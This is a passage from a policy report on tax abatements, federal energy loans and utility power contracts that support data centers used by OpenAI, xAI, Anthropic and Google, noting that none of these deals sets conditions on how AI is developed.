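- OpenAI promised an $80 million community fund, up from an earlier $20 million, but The Current found that the memorandum doesn't include it.
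- OpenAI says the campus will recirculate its cooling water and cut its power use when the grid is under strain.
- An independent accounting firm is to publish an annual audit of whether OpenAI has kept its commitments.

The audit would make a broken promise easier to notice, but it wouldn't by itself let the county enforce the promise. Some of these promises may have become firmer since then. The authority later voted again on the tax relief, along with a $90 million deal that directs money to the county and its school district, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Industrial Authority Approves OpenAI Tax Relief, $90M Deal* (2026).

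Residents objected to the secrecy as much as to the data center. OpenAI insisted on nondisclosure agreements, and the authority's chief executive, Brandt Herndon, remained under one until eight days before the July vote. The authority emailed notice of the meeting to seven people. Three OpenAI representatives attended, but no one from the general public. One resident, Mike Melton, complained that "we didn't hear a peep about this until it was already done" (Van Brimmer, 2026, *OpenAI in Georgia*).

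Herndon responded that his board's meetings are open and that few people ever come. But few people received notice of the meeting, which weakens his defense. Commissioner Roger Burdette, who wasn't under a nondisclosure agreement, said he and others kept quiet because they didn't want to scare OpenAI away. Callanan said the county's industrial zoning rules were strict enough to protect residents without a public discussion. But the county had made data centers a permitted use of the site in 2024, so the project didn't need a zoning change, which would normally have given residents a hearing.

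Octans, the other party to the deal, is an OpenAI affiliate that probably owns little apart from this project. The Current's account mentions no guarantee from OpenAI itself. In Milam County, Texas, by contrast, OpenAI Global reportedly guaranteed the leases that another affiliate signed with its landlord. Without a similar guarantee, Effingham County could have a claim against a company with few assets beyond a half-built campus. A condition about training or testing models would also bind a company that may do neither.

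### X and xAI in Atlanta

The Atlanta deal is the only one of the five that a company training frontier models is known to have signed in its own name. Elon Musk's AI company xAI developed the Grok models, which SpaceX now makes. In December 2024, xAI and the social network X signed a ten-year agreement with Develop Fulton, the economic development agency of Fulton County. Fortune obtained the agreement through a public records request, and Mathews (2025) describes it in *Elon Musk’s xAI is buying equipment—and getting a tax break*.

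X had rented space for over a decade on the campus of Quality Technology Services, a data center landlord. The tax cut applied to $700 million of equipment that X and xAI had bought to put there, so they could get the relief directly as tenants. The agency estimated that the tax cut was worth $10.1 million, or about 1.4% of the equipment's cost.

In return, the companies agreed to offer internships and mentoring, sponsor AI events, hold hackathons, and help local schools develop a curriculum on AI ethics. These activities would cost them about $300,000 a year, so over ten years they would give back about $3 million of the $10.1 million. If they don't carry them out, they must donate to two local education organizations.

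Critics said that X would have put the equipment in Atlanta anyway, that the site would create few jobs, and that the world's richest man didn't need a tax cut. The first objection is hard to settle. X had compared Atlanta with Portland, which somewhat supports the agency's belief that it had to compete. But X was already in the building, and it seems unlikely to have chosen a site for $700 million of equipment to save about $1 million a year unless the two sites were otherwise nearly equal.

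The Atlanta documents refer to the AI work more directly than anything reported from the other four deals. They list the equipment's purpose as building and training AI products for X, such as large language models, but this describes only the companies' plans. The agency's chairman, Kwanza Hall, said xAI had talked about training Grok there, but that things were moving fast and could change. The ethics curriculum is for schoolchildren, and the reported terms include no ethical standard for xAI itself.

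### What a county gains when the lab signs

In a direct deal, local officials know who will use the site, can question the lab before they vote, and have a claim against the lab or its affiliate if a promise is broken. Effingham County's direct deal produced more public promises than Crusoe or Related is known to have made. But those promises cover much the same subjects as the developers' deals, chiefly investment, jobs, water, power and payments. The reported terms of the five deals include no limit on what a lab may train, no requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities, and no duty to report accidents or security breaches.

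Another direct SpaceX deal follows the same pattern, although it is for a chip factory. Commissioners in Grimes County, Texas, gave the company a full tax abatement in exchange for negotiated payments, including $10 million upfront, according to KWHI's *Grimes Co. Commissioners Approve Full Tax Abatement for SpaceX Facility*.

One reason may be that local officials negotiate over problems within their county. The Current reports that some Effingham residents were also worried about AI's effects on the economy and on democracy. But a development authority has little expertise in these issues, and addressing them would bring little local benefit. The authority may also fear losing the project, because OpenAI was considering several locations and a condition that only one county imposes gives the company a reason to choose another.

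The value of the tax relief limits what a county can demand, because a company that objects to a condition can give up the relief and build anyway if it has the land, power and permits it needs. Something similar happened in Freestone County, Texas, in June 2026, after the developer CyrusOne withdrew its request for an abatement on the second phase of a project. County Judge Lloyd Lane, the county's chief elected official, said in the Freestone County Times' *CyrusOne rescinds tax abatement request*, "We can't hold them to anything." The company still had to obey environmental laws, but the county could no longer seek further conditions in exchange for the abatement.

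Developers often say that they won't build without tax relief. Crusoe's 2026 contract with Haskell County, Texas, includes a formal statement to that effect about a project whose first phase would cost about $1 billion. Such statements help officials justify an abatement, so they are weak evidence of what the company would do. A company's behavior after a refusal would be better evidence. Commissioners in Leon County, Texas, rejected Crusoe's first application in July 2026 (Graves, 2026, *Leon County commissioners reject initial tax break application*). If Crusoe builds there without an abatement, its claims elsewhere will be less convincing.

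By this reasoning, Effingham County could have asked for more than it did. Its tax relief is worth roughly $58 million a year to OpenAI. An annual outside review of the site's security, for example, would probably cost far less, so OpenAI would have had a financial reason to accept it. The Atlanta agency had much less to offer, about $1 million a year. A condition that delayed the release of a model could cost a lab more than either tax break is worth.

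St. Louis set conditions on a data center's tenants without offering any tax incentive. The developer needed a permit, and the city negotiated a community benefits agreement, according to the City of St. Louis' *Data center permit approved*. The developer may not lease to tenants that mainly mine cryptocurrency or have other "undesirable business uses", and it must publicly disclose its tenants unless national security prevents it. The city can seek financial compensation if the developer breaks specific provisions.

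Both terms depend on who the tenant is and what it does, so they are more relevant to a lab than a promise of 357 jobs, though neither concerns AI safety. A city could use the same method to bar tenants that refuse outside testing of their models, but it would still have to enforce the rule against the landlord.

### Gaps in the local records

Reporters looked into these five deals because the projects were huge, the companies were famous or residents were angry, so the deals are not a random sample. The Current needed 12 public records requests to reconstruct the Effingham negotiations, and few local news organizations have the staff for that. A small county could have negotiated an unusual condition on AI work without anyone outside the county noticing.

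Confidentiality agreements make the problem worse. Herndon estimates that about three-quarters of the projects he works on involve them. They usually cover the negotiations rather than the final tax agreement, which is often a public record. But related contracts can stay secret longer, and OpenAI's electricity contract with Georgia Power, for example, isn't public. No condition on AI conduct in these deals is publicly known, but undisclosed ones may exist.

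The dollar figures need even more caution. Announced investment at Abilene went from $2.4 billion in 2021 to $3.4 billion in late 2024 and $47 billion in 2025, as the project changed. The tax bill depends on assessed value, and none of these figures is an assessed value. In Effingham County, OpenAI may hire its own appraiser to estimate the value of its property, subject to the county's approval. If the appraiser values three-year-old chips at very little, the county could collect much less than $870 million even if OpenAI keeps every promise.

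## Federal energy loans to utilities and reactor restarts

In February 2026, the US Department of Energy closed $26.5 billion of loans to Georgia Power and Alabama Power, the largest loan package in the department's history. Georgia Power has contracted to supply OpenAI's planned data center in Effingham County, so OpenAI could benefit from a loan it did not apply for. AJC's *Georgia Power gets largest federal energy loan to aid data center expansion* (2026) links the package directly to the growth of data centers in the state.

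### How the loans work

The Energy Department's lending arm is the Office of Energy Dominance Financing, which was called the Loan Programs Office until the Trump administration renamed it. Its main tool is Section 1706 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which Congress added in 2022 and loosened in July 2025. *Energy infrastructure reinvestment financing*, the section's current text in the U.S. Code, lets a project qualify by bringing back or replacing energy infrastructure that has shut down, raising the output of infrastructure that still runs, or supplying power that the grid needs to stay reliable. Restarting a closed reactor fits the first description, and building a gas plant can fit the third.

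The office can issue new Section 1706 guarantees until September 30, 2028, and has more than $289 billion of lending authority across its programs, according to Power Magazine's *Southern Co. Lands Largest Loan in DOE History*.

Latitude Media reports that the Treasury funds the Georgia and Alabama loans and the Energy Department guarantees them. The utilities therefore borrow more cheaply than they could from private lenders, and taxpayers carry the risk of default.

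A regulated utility recovers its interest costs through customers' bills, if its state regulator agrees. If a federal loan saves a utility $10 million a year in interest on a new gas plant, the regulator can lower bills by that amount at the next rate review. The saving doesn't have to go to the customers who use the new plant. A former official in the loan office told Latitude Media that it doesn't really matter what the loan funds, because "it's all blended together under the umbrella of the utility."

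Other power plant owners sell electricity at market prices or under private contracts, and no regulator cuts their prices when their interest costs fall. They keep the saving unless a contract shares it with the buyer. This applies to the owners of the three reactors the government is helping to restart, at least for those plants.

### Who has borrowed

The table lists the 2024 loan for the Palisades reactor and the office's main energy loans since October 2025. It leaves out loans for other purposes, such as making fertilizer. An uprate is an upgrade that increases a reactor's output.

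| Borrower | Date | Amount | Purpose | Data center customers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtec | September 2024 | Up to $1.52 billion | Restart the Palisades reactor, Michigan | None |
| AEP Transmission | October 2025 | $1.6 billion | Rebuild or upgrade 5,000 miles of power lines in five states | None |
| Constellation | November 2025 | $1 billion | Restart the Crane reactor, Pennsylvania | Microsoft |
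| Georgia Power and Alabama Power | February 2026 | $26.5 billion | Gas plants, nuclear uprates, batteries, power lines | None for the loan itself, though Georgia Power will supply OpenAI |
| DTE Gas | June 2026 | $1.6 billion | Modernize gas pipes in Michigan | None |
| AEP Texas | July 2026 | Up to $3.26 billion | About 100 transmission projects | None |
| NextEra | September 2026 | Up to $1.9 billion | Restart the Duane Arnold reactor, Iowa | Google |
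| Alliant | October 2026 | $5.1 billion | Gas plants, energy storage, upgrades in Iowa and Wisconsin | None |
| Westinghouse and partners | June 2026 | $17.5 billion, conditional | Components for ten large reactors | None |
| Constellation | October 2026 | Up to $5 billion, conditional | Nuclear uprates in three states | Amazon, Google and Meta |
| Grid United | November 2026 | Up to $2.8 billion, conditional | Transmission link in Wyoming | None |

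The closed loans total about $42.5 billion, and the Georgia and Alabama package accounts for more than 60% of that. The last three rows are conditional commitments totaling $25.3 billion. The Energy Department intends to make these loans, but the borrowers must first meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions, according to its announcement of the Wyoming commitment, *Energy Department Announces $2.8 Billion Loan to Strengthen Grid Reliability* (2026).

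No AI lab is a borrower. The Department of Energy often cites AI as a reason for a loan without saying which company will use the power. In its *Energy Department Closes Loan to AEP Texas* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the money would support AI, manufacturing and the Permian Basin, a large oil and gas region. The transmission lines funded by the loan will serve many customers, so nobody can sensibly assign the loan to one of them.

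The conditional Constellation loan is easier to connect to particular companies. *Trump administration offers Constellation Energy $5 billion loan to expand nuclear power* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the eight plants involved supply Amazon, Google and Meta. Google and Amazon also sell cloud services to Anthropic, but that doesn't give Anthropic any claim on the reactors' output or the savings from the loan.

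The $17.5 billion for reactor components is even less directly connected to any data center. It would support up to five two-reactor projects, and Westinghouse and its partner would each have to put $500 million into a project before drawing on the federal money, according to Power Magazine's *World's Largest Energy Lender Steers Federal Financing Toward Baseload, Transmission, and Nuclear*. Westinghouse had letters of intent with seven possible partners. Walton (2026) reports in *DOE offers $17.5B in loans to help build 10 large nuclear reactors* that the research firm Capstone expected Dominion, DTE and Entergy to be among the utilities that could benefit.

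### The three reactor restarts

None of the three reactors had returned to operation by the end of November 2026. Their owners have already sold much of the future output, which shows who will use it.

Duane Arnold has the closest link to a frontier lab because the main buyer of its power, Google, also trains the Gemini models. Google has agreed to buy most of the Iowa reactor's power for 25 years, for its cloud and AI infrastructure in the state, according to The Next Web's *US closes $1.9bn loan to restart the Iowa nuclear plant powering Google*. It is unknown how much of the power will go to training Gemini rather than to search, video or cloud customers.

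NextEra aims to restart the reactor in 2029, Utility Dive reports. When the loan closed, the restart still needed approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* (2026).

NextEra announced the Google deal nearly a year before the loan closed. Unless the contract adjusts the price for financing costs, NextEra probably keeps the interest saving. If the federal rate is one percentage point below what private lenders would charge, the saving is $19 million a year on the full loan, or about $4 for each megawatt-hour the 615-megawatt reactor would produce at 90% of capacity. The Next Web notes that the government hasn't explained how the restart will reduce household bills.

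Crane is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania. Its owner, Constellation, has a 20-year deal to supply Microsoft's data centers, according to ENR. Microsoft develops its own AI models and sells cloud computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the power may support a frontier lab's work. But Crane's link to OpenAI or Anthropic is weaker than the link to a lab at Duane Arnold, because neither company is a party to the power contract and Microsoft can use the electricity for other customers. Constellation has moved its target for restarting the 835-megawatt reactor from 2028 to 2027, after the regional grid operator sped up its approvals, ENR reports.

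Palisades, in Michigan, has no known link to a frontier lab. Its announced buyers are two electric cooperatives that supply mostly rural areas, Wolverine Power Cooperative in Michigan and Hoosier Energy in Indiana. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future*, a web page about the department's support for data centers, nonetheless includes the Palisades loan. More electricity on the regional grid could help data centers indirectly, but the cooperatives hold the contracts for the power.

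Palisades is the nearest of the three to restarting. Workers have loaded all 204 fuel assemblies, and the reactor is in cold shutdown, with its coolant below 200 degrees Fahrenheit, according to *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (World Nuclear News, 2026). Holtec had to pause fuel loading in September after one assembly tilted out of position. It must still test the plant's systems, start a nuclear chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid. During a visit in October, Wright said the plant would restart before the end of 2026 (Combs, *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year*, 2026).

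The federal loan is less than half of the public money for Palisades. Postelwait reports in *DOE Delivers $26.5 Billion in Loans to Southern Co* that Michigan has invested $400 million and the US Department of Agriculture has provided more than $1.3 billion. Including the loan, public support for the 805-megawatt reactor totals more than $3.2 billion. None of the reactor's known customers is an AI company.

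### What the Georgia loan could be worth to OpenAI

The Georgia and Alabama loans will reduce interest costs by more than $300 million a year once the utilities have received all the money, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History* (2026). That saving is about 1.1% of the $26.5 billion in loans, so the federal interest rate is roughly 1.1 percentage points lower than the rate on private borrowing.

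This fits reasonably well with the department's other estimate, that customers will save over $7 billion. Saving $300 million a year for the full 30-year term would come to $9 billion, but the utilities can draw the money gradually until September 2033 and will presumably repay some of it before the term ends. The estimated savings from the AEP Texas loan are smaller relative to its size, at $685 million over 30 years, or about $23 million a year (0.7% of the loan).

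Georgia Power's share of the Southern package is $22.4 billion, which would save it about $253 million a year at the same rate. To estimate what an even split would give OpenAI, we assume that Georgia Power sells about 90 terawatt-hours (90 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity a year to retail customers, roughly its recent level. OpenAI's site would use 28 terawatt-hours a year if it drew its full 3.2 gigawatts around the clock.

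Adding OpenAI would bring total sales to 118 terawatt-hours, with nearly a quarter going to OpenAI. If the saving were divided evenly per kilowatt-hour, OpenAI would get about $60 million a year, and a household that uses 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year would get about $26.

OpenAI's share would be smaller if other customers' use grew. Power Magazine reports that Southern Company, which owns both utilities, expects retail sales to rise by an average of 10% a year from 2026 through 2030. If Georgia Power's other sales grew that fast, they would reach about 145 terawatt-hours, and OpenAI's share would fall to $41 million. If the site also averaged only 80% of its contracted power, the share would fall to about $34 million.

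So an even split might be worth $34 million to $60 million a year to OpenAI once the site is complete and Georgia Power has drawn the whole loan. The upper end is about equal to the value of Effingham's tax abatement. If the power cost $50 per megawatt-hour, OpenAI would save 3% or 4% of its electricity bill. That would be useful but is unlikely to determine whether it builds the site.

### Why OpenAI may get more or less than an even share

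Georgia's regulators have frozen Georgia Power's rates through at least the end of 2028. A lower interest bill doesn't automatically reduce those rates, so until then the saving may mostly offset the company's other costs or strengthen its finances. Power Magazine explains that the loan could also improve Southern's ratio of cash flow to debt, which credit rating agencies watch. Shareholders could benefit from that even if customers eventually receive the full interest saving.

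After 2028, a lot depends on OpenAI's contract, which isn't public. Southern negotiates prices individually with its largest customers rather than charging them a standard rate. Its chief financial officer, David Poroch, told analysts that these contracts cover at least the full extra annual cost of serving the customer, including the cost of capital, and that data centers commit for at least 15 years.

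If OpenAI agreed to a fixed price, it might receive none of the saving, and regulators could direct all of it to households and smaller businesses. But OpenAI could get more than an even share if its price depended on the actual financing cost of the plants built to serve it. For example, if Georgia Power used $8 billion of the loan for those plants, it would save about $90 million a year in interest on that part.

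The politics favor giving other customers priority. The department's web page on AI promotes the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies are supposed to bring or buy their own power supplies, pay for grid upgrades and negotiate separate rates. Gregory Beard, who runs the loan office, said the office would review each project in the Southern package, including those related to data centers, to make sure it lowers costs for ratepayers, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOE gives $26.5 billion loan, largest ever, for energy projects*. OpenAI will be a ratepayer too, but a regulator trying to lower household bills is unlikely to give it priority.

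When Georgia Power sought approval for new power plants in December 2025, it estimated that its expansion would bring existing customers at least $1.7 billion of benefits from 2029 through 2031. State regulators will decide how to divide the costs and savings among different kinds of customers.

### What a utility has to promise

An electric utility that applies for a Section 1706 guarantee must assure the department that it "shall pass on any financial benefit" to its customers or the communities it serves. This is the section's only provision about the borrower's customers, and it places no requirements on them.

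The wording leaves the utility and its regulator a lot of freedom. It has no formula for dividing the money and no deadline, and it doesn't distinguish households from data centers. Because it refers to customers *or* communities, a utility might satisfy it without lowering OpenAI's price. RMI, an energy research group, advises utilities in *High electricity prices utilities have a coupon for that* to work with regulators on how to recover the costs, so that customers get the most from the loan.

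Even if OpenAI receives part of the savings, Section 1706 doesn't require it to test its models, report accidents or disclose how much electricity it uses. OpenAI gives the department no assurance and doesn't have to sign the loan agreement. If Georgia Power failed to pass on the savings, the department's complaint would be against Georgia Power.

The promise to pass benefits on to customers may not apply to the reactor restarts. Section 1706 doesn't define "electric utility", and a company that sells a reactor's output under a private contract may not count as one for this purpose. Even if NextEra does count, Google will be Duane Arnold's main customer, so NextEra could apparently keep its promise by giving most of the benefit to Google.

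The original program, as printed in an older version of the U.S. Code, included the same promise about financial benefits but also required applicants to analyze how their project would affect nearby communities. Projects that replaced closed facilities with fossil-fuel generation needed emissions controls. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the July 2025 law removed both requirements, neither of which had placed any obligation on electricity customers.

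The Energy Department can still negotiate terms beyond those in Section 1706, because another section of the same law gives the energy secretary discretion over the terms of guarantees. It could ask a utility to include a flow-down condition in its contracts with data centers. But none of the loan announcements mentions such a condition about AI, and it is uncertain whether a court would uphold one that had little to do with energy or repayment.

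### How much the department can change later

The Department of Energy has shown that it will revisit its loans when its priorities change. On January 22, 2026, it announced that it was restructuring, revising or eliminating more than $83 billion of Biden-era loans and conditional commitments, according to its *LPO Press Releases*. That was about 80% of the $104 billion it had reviewed. Power Magazine reports that the department had canceled or was canceling almost $30 billion and was revising another $53 billion.

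Much of this happened before the borrowers had final agreements. The department withdrew a conditional commitment of nearly $5 billion for Grain Belt Express, a power line meant to carry renewable electricity from Kansas. It also withdrew a $716 million commitment for transmission upgrades to connect offshore wind in New Jersey, according to RTO Insider's *DOE Loan Programs Office*.

Most of what Alliant's loan would fund changed between the first offer and the final agreement. In January 2025 the Department of Energy's loan office offered guarantees totaling more than $3 billion for about 2,000 megawatts of wind power and battery storage, according to its *LPO Announces Conditional Commitment to Alliant Energy to Improve Grid Resilience* (2025). By October 2026 the package had grown to $5.1 billion for gas plants, energy storage and upgrades to existing plants, according to the department's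 *Energy Department Closes $5.1 Billion Loan to Lower Electricity Costs* (2026).

Southern's case was similar. The former loan official told Latitude Media that Southern's original application was for around $20 billion and included solar projects. Southern could have closed the loan before Trump took office but asked the department to wait, then negotiated a version with 5 gigawatts of new gas generation and no solar. The department got a very different set of power plants because Southern wanted the money and hadn't yet signed.

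A closed loan should be harder for the department to change, but not impossible. The utility PG&E closed a $15 billion guarantee on the Biden administration's last day and expected it to save customers more than $100 million a year. It later told investors that uncertainty about the loan would increase costs for customers. In 2025, the department renegotiated its closed loan to the mining company Lithium Americas, which had not yet drawn any money, and obtained the right to buy small stakes in the company and its mine.

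Georgia Power and Alabama Power can draw on their loans until September 2033, so the department will have leverage over them for several years. The draws are subject to conditions, and Beard has promised to review the projects one by one. The department might refuse to fund a power plant for a data center unless the utility agreed to new terms, though the utility could challenge any demand its loan agreement doesn't allow. Federal courts are already considering whether some of the department's cancellations were legal.

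If the department amended Georgia Power's loan, the new terms would bind only the utility. To change OpenAI's power contract, Georgia Power would have to persuade OpenAI to agree or wait for the contract to come up for renewal. A later administration could also drop the new terms, as the current one dropped the emphasis on clean energy.

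## Electricity contracts and rate cases

State utility regulators decide how a utility divides its costs among its customers, so they largely determine whether a data center covers the costs it causes. A power deal is public support for the data center if it pays less than those costs, or if other customers bear the risk that it will leave early.

### How a shared grid upgrade affects bills

Suppose a utility spends $400 million a year on its power plants and lines, and its customers use 8 million megawatt-hours. It spreads the cost evenly, at $50 per megawatt-hour. Then a data center opens and uses another 2 million megawatt-hours, and the utility adds the cost of serving it to the same pool. The table shows the resulting prices, excluding fuel costs.

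| Situation | Added cost per year | Data center pays | Price per megawatt-hour | Yearly bill for a household using 12 megawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | None | Nothing | $50.00 | $600 |
| It needs only a new substation | $12 million | $82 million | $41.20 | $494 |
| It needs new power plants too | $150 million | $110 million | $55.00 | $660 |
| It leaves after the utility builds them | $150 million | Nothing | $68.75 | $825 |

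If the utility only has to build a substation, the data center pays far more than the costs it causes, so other customers' bills fall even though they share the cost of the upgrade. If the utility needs new power plants, the data center pays $40 million a year less than the costs it causes, and other customers pay the difference.

The last row is an example of a stranded cost, the expense left over when a utility builds something for a customer that then leaves. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) reviews how other states handle this problem. Large-load tariffs are a common solution. AEP Ohio's tariff, which regulators approved in 2025, requires new data centers to pay for up to 12 years for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less.

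In April, Wisconsin's Public Service Commission (PSC, 2026) approved a tariff for We Energies' very large customers. It said that without one, large data centers would get service with no conditions designed specifically to protect existing customers. It also ordered more reporting on the utility's agreements with very large customers.

### The Kentucky contract for Anthropic's site

Case 2026-00115 at the Kentucky Public Service Commission concerned a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville, where TeraWulf is building the data center that Anthropic will lease. Justified DataPower, a TeraWulf subsidiary, signed the power contract in March 2026 with Kenergy, the local electric cooperative, and Big Rivers, a larger cooperative that supplies Kenergy. Anthropic didn't sign it, and TeraWulf didn't announce the lease until July.

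Big Rivers will buy electricity for the site in the markets of MISO, the regional grid operator, and pass the cost through to Justified DataPower "dollar-for-dollar", according to TeraWulf's *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet* (2026). It won't use its own power plants to serve the site. If market prices jump during a winter storm, Justified DataPower pays the higher price. Big Rivers may also buy some of the energy through private contracts, according to its *Response to the Commission Staff’s Second Request for Information* (2026), and Justified DataPower would pay for those too.

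The smelter's transmission lines can still carry 482 megawatts, so the site may need few upgrades. Justified DataPower must deposit the estimated cost of any new facilities and pay for overruns. It will also pay more than $10 million a year to use the existing lines and more than $16 million a year in extra fees to the two cooperatives. Big Rivers has lost about $40 million in transmission revenue since the smelter closed in 2022. The deal therefore looks most like the second row of the table, where a new customer helps pay for existing equipment.

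Other customers may not receive the money right away. When Big Rivers earns more than a set margin, it uses 60% of the excess to pay down old costs that customers still owe and returns 40% as bill credits. In years when it doesn't exceed that margin, the data center's fees would produce no credits.

The collateral must equal twice the highest expected monthly bill. TeraWulf expects a 3% school tax on its electricity to raise about $7 million a year. That implies an annual power bill of about $233 million, or about $39 million for two average months. Part of that bill is for capacity, meaning power plants' commitment to be available when demand is high. Justified DataPower must secure or prepay the capacity separately, a full year at a time. If its unpaid bills exceed the monthly collateral, Big Rivers can invoice it daily, and Kenergy can cut off the power if a payment is one business day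 late.

Big Rivers' *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026), the cover letter for the contract, describes a six-year take-or-pay obligation for the full 482 megawatts. The obligation covers the fees and transmission charges, about $26 million a year, but not unused energy. It seems to last somewhat longer under the contract itself, because Justified DataPower can give notice of a reduction only after the sixth year and must do so at least 18 months before the reduction takes effect.

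After that, Justified DataPower can greatly reduce its contracted power. The fees per kilowatt rise as it cuts back, which recovers some of the lost revenue, and Big Rivers can resell the unused transmission capacity. The public text of the contract has no exit fee. If Justified DataPower failed in its second year, the cooperatives could draw on the collateral and sue for their direct losses, but they would be suing a subsidiary whose main asset might be the failed project. Big Rivers' *Response to the Initial Data Requests of the Attorney General* (2026) describes the utility's exposure to unpaid bills as short-term and limited. That seems fair for energy, which Big Rivers buys as the customer needs it, but less certain for several years of promised fees.

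The Kentucky Public Service Commission approved the contract on August 21, 2026, according to its docket page, *View Case Filings for* (2026). Any amendment will also need its approval. *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County* (Niemeyer, 2026) reports that the commission found "adequate protections" for ratepayers in its 30-page order. The commission also found that the terms give TeraWulf no unreasonable preference over other customers, according to a TeraWulf press release (2026).

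Few outsiders tested the evidence. The state attorney general was the only party to the case that wasn't also a party to the contract, and supported TeraWulf's request for a fast review, according to a June order of the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026). Residents spoke at a public meeting in July, but the commission took no evidence there. The companies then asked the commission to decide the case from the written record.

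The contract does not protect against two possible costs. A lawyer with an environmental group warned that ratepayers could have to pay for regional transmission lines that serve the data center. The site could also raise prices in the MISO markets by adding demand without adding a power plant. Justified DataPower and everyone else who buys in those markets would then pay more. Big Rivers' members have some protection from higher market prices, because the cooperative supplies them mainly from its own plants and long-term sources.

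The contract gives the cooperatives little power over Anthropic. They can enter the site to reach electrical equipment, but the contract excludes "the data center itself". They can request reports, but only on matters connected with the contract. The contract also needs approval from the Rural Utilities Service, a federal lender to rural cooperatives, unless the parties waive this requirement. The agency could in principle ask for more at that point, but it would be asking TeraWulf and the cooperatives, since Anthropic isn't a party to the contract.

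### The Michigan and Georgia contracts

| Site | Customer in the power contract | Lab that will use the site | Known minimum commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawesville, Kentucky | Justified DataPower, a TeraWulf subsidiary | Anthropic | Fees and transmission charges on 482 megawatts for at least six years |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Green Chile Ventures, a project company | OpenAI, through Oracle | 80% of contracted power for 19 years |
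| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI, by its own account | OpenAI | Not public |

DTE, the Michigan utility, has a much longer commitment from its customer, Green Chile Ventures, than Big Rivers has from its own. Green Chile Ventures must also pay for a large set of batteries. But neither Oracle nor OpenAI signed the contract in its own name.

Michigan's regulators approved the deal in December 2025 without the full hearing that Attorney General Dana Nessel had wanted, but they made DTE responsible for costs that the data center fails to cover. That puts the remaining risk on DTE's shareholders. Big Rivers has no shareholders, only member cooperatives owned by their customers, so any loss would eventually reach those customers. TeraWulf argues that nonprofit cooperatives have no incentive to subsidize a data center. The cooperatives may have negotiated carefully, but they still have nobody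 else to absorb a loss.

In Georgia, the commission changed its rules in January 2025 to let Georgia Power impose special terms on new customers that use more than 100 megawatts. The utility can require longer contracts and higher minimum payments, and can collect the cost of new lines as it builds them. OpenAI makes a stronger claim, that under the commission's rules the cost of serving its site "cannot be passed on to existing ratepayers."

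That is a strong reading of a rule that mostly just lets the utility protect other customers. It is fairly easy to charge OpenAI for a line that runs only to its campus, but harder to decide who should pay for a power plant that serves the whole grid. For example, Van Brimmer reports that Georgia Power is adding a gas turbine at Plant McIntosh, near the site. The utility told county commissioners about it in February 2025, apparently before OpenAI first contacted the county. OpenAI may use much of the turbine's output, but regulators could reasonably spread the turbine's cost across all customers.

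### Evidence that costs shift to other customers

*Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), by Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, is the best-known study of how data centers' costs can reach other customers. It reviews nearly 50 regulatory proceedings about data centers and describes several ways this can happen. A utility can give a data center a low price in a confidential contract and recover the rest of the cost from the public. Rules for dividing the cost of regional transmission lines can make households pay for lines that data centers made necessary. A data center that connects directly to a power plant may also avoid some charges for using the grid.

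The study shows how a subsidy can arise and why regulators may miss it, but doesn't measure how much money data centers receive this way, partly because of secrecy. In Kentucky, Big Rivers redacted its negotiated rates and asked the commission to keep them confidential indefinitely, arguing that competitors could use them and that TeraWulf might have gone elsewhere if it had expected disclosure. Outsiders can still estimate one of the rates at about $2.60 per kilowatt per month, based on a fee of $15 million a year on 482 megawatts. But without the utility's detailed costs, they can't tell whether that rate favors either side.

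The effect on regional prices is easier to estimate. PJM runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, and its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculates what PJM's capacity auctions would have cost without data centers. It attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction, or 40%, to data centers. For that auction and the two before it combined, it attributed $23.1 billion, or 49%.

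These estimates include data centers that PJM expects but that haven't been built, so some of the cost comes from forecasts that may prove too high. They also hold the supply of power plants roughly fixed, although developers might have built fewer plants if they had expected less demand. Still, the calculation shows that a good contract isn't enough, because a data center can pay all its bills and still raise the price of capacity for millions of people in other states.

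Ohio has had to deal with both kinds of cost. AEP Ohio's tariff addresses the risk that data centers use less power than they reserve. The state's regulator, the PUCO, has since set up a separate process to protect the utility's customers from energy costs that data centers could cause. AEP Ohio buys power at auction for customers who haven't chosen another supplier, and a few very large users joining that group could change the price for all of them.

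### The case that large users lower bills

Utilities and data center companies reply that a big new customer spreads fixed costs over more sales. *Leveraging Large Loads to Improve the US Electricity System* (2026), by the consulting firm Bates White, makes this argument using old debts as an example. We Energies financed $100 million of its unrecovered investment in a retired coal plant with bonds that customers repay through their bills. The more electricity a utility sells, the less each customer pays toward such a debt.

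Kentucky's attorney general makes a similar argument about TeraWulf's second planned site, near Ashland. The office said in a filing that the data center could help offset the cost of a cooling tower at the Mitchell power plant (Tate, 2026, *Data center could help lower cost of Kentucky Power cooling tower project*). The office represents ratepayers in utility cases, so it has less reason than TeraWulf to exaggerate the benefit. But Kentucky Power, the local utility, belongs to PJM, where the market monitor found the large effect on capacity costs, so a household that pays less for the cooling tower could also pay more for capacity.

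Some statistical evidence also supports the industry's view. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that states with faster growth in electricity use tended to see smaller price increases since 2019. Much of that growth happened while the grid had spare capacity, as in the second row of the table. Virginia's legislative research agency concluded in 2024 that data centers were paying their share under existing rates, but that the power plants and lines needed for further growth would probably raise everyone's bills. Virginia's forecast is probably the better guide for the gigawatt sites that labs now want, unless a site reuses an old industrial connection, as Hawesville does.

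### Promises to cover electricity costs

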